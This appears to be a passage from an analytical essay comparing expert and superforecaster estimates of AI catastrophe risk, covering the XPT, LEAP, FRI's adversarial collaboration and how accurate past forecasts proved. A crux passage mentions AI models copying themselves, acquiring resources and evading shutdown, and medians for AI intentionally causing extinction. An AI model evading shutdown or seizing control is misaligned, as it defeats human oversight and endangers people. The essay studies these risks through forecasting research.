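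The XPT's experts may have been more worried than LEAP's because they expected AI to advance faster. FRI also asked LEAP's members to suppose that progress by 2030 would be slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate for catastrophe by 2100 as 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, which is close to the XPT experts' 12%. If the XPT attracted people who took rapid progress for granted, that could explain much of the difference, even if the two groups agreed about how dangerous a very capable AI would be.

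FRI's chief executive has expressed surprise at how few experts in its studies predict the kind of transformation that people in AI safety and the heads of AI companies talk about. FRI now plans to recruit more people who do. That would make the two groups easier to compare, but the raw median of any such panel would be harder to interpret.

General pessimism may also have contributed. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, whereas the XPT's experts in all fields had put it at 20% and its superforecasters at about 9%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of pessimism, though, because the figures include the risk from AI.

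All these estimates depend heavily on the threshold for harm. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. For the same reason, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is of little use for checking the XPT. As Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, explains, a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation was enough to count as catastrophic. By that definition, its experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk, which sounds far more alarming than anything from FRI.

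In LEAP, the superforecasters' median for the smaller event was 70%, slightly higher than the experts', which reverses the pattern in the XPT. The two groups also mostly agreed in the first three waves, though the superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

According to FRI's chief executive, its 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is another case of relative agreement. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of experts on a virology problem-solving test.

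Experts and superforecasters may agree on these questions because FRI recruited the experts differently, or because the questions concern nearer or less extreme events than human extinction by 2100. A superforecaster who finds extinction far-fetched may easily imagine a large epidemic or a disastrous cyberattack. Separating the two explanations would require comparing LEAP superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100.

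### How much of the difference comes from recruitment

LEAP's figures are lower, as one would expect if the XPT's recruitment had roughly doubled its estimates. But the gap could also come from the four years between the studies or from the mix of professions, since LEAP's panel includes many economists and policy specialists, whereas the XPT figures come from AI experts alone. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between LEAP's professional groups, which suggests that the mix of professions isn't the main reason, although their comparison covered questions about progress and adoption.

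The later date could have raised or lowered the estimates of LEAP's members. AI advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026. If this made experts more worried, LEAP's members would have given even lower estimates in 2022, and the effect of recruitment would be larger than the table suggests. If experts instead became less worried, because they had lived with capable AI for several years without a catastrophe, the effect would be smaller. No one asked LEAP's members the XPT's question in 2022, so there is no way to check.

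FRI's published highlights from the ninth wave cover catastrophe rather than extinction, so comparing them with the headline 3% requires a further assumption about how the two risks relate. The XPT experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. Applying these proportions to LEAP's 5% gives an extinction risk of about 0.9% to 1.25% by 2100. This is a guess about what LEAP's experts would answer, but it falls within the 0.6% to 1.5% range that the earlier calculation suggested for AI experts in general.

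The conference surveys suggest a higher figure, and they sampled AI researchers more directly. But their question was much less similar to the XPT's, so LEAP is better evidence of the size of the bias. Even LEAP's experts put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at more than twice the XPT superforecasters' estimate, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

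## Follow-up studies of the disagreement and of forecasting accuracy

Recruitment may explain only part of the gap between the two sides. In April and May 2023, FRI looked for other causes through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and the journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). FRI has since compared some of the XPT's forecasts with what happened, which gives a first indication of whether its experts were worse forecasters as well as an unusual sample.

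### The adversarial collaboration

FRI selected 11 "sceptics" from the XPT participants who had put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%. It looked for people who had explained their forecasts well and were good to work with, and chose nine superforecasters and two domain experts. It also sought 11 "concerned" people who would probably put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI.

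Because FRI chose people for their beliefs, the study can't show how common those beliefs are. FRI could have found 11 concerned experts whether such people made up half the profession or one per cent of it. But the study can show why the disagreement persists. If the two sides disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, for instance, eight weeks of debate should bring them closer.

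The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Lack of effort doesn't explain why the two sides changed their views so little. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The sceptics also read recommended material on AI risk, and most of them attended sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. In a closing survey, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

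The debate contributed little even to the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which may have come from the discussion.

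This is further evidence against the idea that people who study the arguments for AI risk will generally come to share the concern. But FRI's choice of sceptics weakens this evidence. They had all taken part in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so months of argument had already failed to persuade them. AI researchers who had never come across the arguments might have responded differently.

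### What keeps the two sides apart

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median probability was 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

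Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate above 1% by 2030, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The sceptics must therefore consider any event that would alarm them unlikely. If METR reported those abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%.

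Each side also gave a lot of weight to changes of mind among its own people. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more when asked again in 2030. For the concerned group, the most informative of the 2030 questions was whether three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would have halved their estimates. That result would not have changed the median sceptic's own estimate.

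Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly saw such changes of mind as signs of new evidence, rather than as an example to follow. Still, if people in the AI-risk community tend to change their minds together, a dozen of them in a sample of 32 provide fewer than a dozen independent opinions. The same may be true of superforecasters.

The two groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave fairly similar probabilities that AI would do severe harm within the next 1,000 years, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. They disagreed mainly about when:

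| Severe harm from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

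The groups' agreement over 1,000 years comes partly from counting very different harms together. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%, but the sceptics were more worried about people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse (4% against 2%). The gap did not depend on whether a few people would survive, since the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100 were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

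A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the definition of catastrophe was too narrow in another way, because it left out cases where AI takes control of the world but many people survive and the economy keeps growing. The reader estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of expected AI catastrophes.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long chain of failures. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other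 subjects. If its members reason this way only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

If styles of reasoning sustain the disagreement, recruitment could matter in a way that counting EA meetup attendees would not reveal. A notice on the EA Forum may attract people who find long theoretical arguments convincing, while short-range forecasting tournaments may reward people who predict slow change. Each route into the XPT would then have favoured people with a particular view of AI, without anyone intending it.

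In another FRI study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about early signs that would change their estimates of AI extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. All the experts were highly concerned and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so this study also couldn't separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion.

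### How accurate the XPT's forecasts were

An unrepresentative group can still forecast well, and the XPT's short-range questions offer a first test of the participants' accuracy. The 38 that had resolved by mid-2025 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

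Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change, or the rule of predicting that current trends would continue. One reason is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes of three language-model tests and to the result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students at which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

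| Actual outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The experts had predicted the first Olympiad gold for 2030 and the superforecasters for 2035.

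The four results are far from independent, because all of them reflect AI's faster-than-expected progress. Treated as a single test, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, which is modest evidence. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the ratio between the probabilities that the two groups' forecasts imply for all four together.

On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate where progress was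 quick and less accurate where it was disappointing.

This would make sense if people tend to enter a field because they believe in its potential, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest AI researchers do. It is also a reason not to treat the AI results as proof of better judgment.

The results count against one version of the complaint about recruitment, that people in the AI-risk community had convinced one another to expect too much of AI. The experts, some of whom came from that community, underestimated progress on average, though by less than the superforecasters did. But these averages cover all the experts, so they don't show whether those worried about AI risk forecast more accurately than the rest.

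These results don't validate the 3% either, because someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but their final estimates of the risk of catastrophe still differed by more than a factor of 150. Fast progress should perhaps worry the sceptics somewhat, though. They placed much of the danger in later centuries, and some of it would fall in this century if AI became dominant sooner than they expected.

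FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the earlier hint, from the reciprocal scores, that the better forecasters among the experts were less worried, but it doesn't support the higher estimates either. Since the resolved questions also covered climate and weapons, FRI could have missed a link between accuracy in forecasting AI and concern about it.

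### More recent forecasts

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared predictions with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only slightly so. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

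Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they reached $100 billion by July. Forecasters did better on AI's wider effects. Most had expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

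One of the biggest forecasting misses came from a more representative sample. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Conference authors probably represent the views of AI researchers better than the XPT's recruits do, but that doesn't make them good at predicting AI progress.

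Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA movement, and is not a neutral judge of whether people in that movement expect too much of AI. Todd also chose which forecasts to revisit, rather than taking a systematic sample. But the forecasts Todd judged too slow include Todd's own.

The Millennium Prize result also bears on one of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration, which asked whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics had put the probability at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, so the sceptics look less wrong on this question. By their own forecasts, neither group should now change its mind much. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10% respectively.

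Another crux was whether an AI system would be more accurate in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters. The concerned group had given this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. AI is already close to that level. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a contest that summer on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

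Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unknown how well AI forecasters' success carries over to less conventional questions. The same doubt applies to human superforecasters' predictions about 2100.

The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The adversarial collaboration's remaining short-range cruxes resolve at about the same time. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a clearly better record for either side in 2030 should count in favour of its forecasts for 2100.
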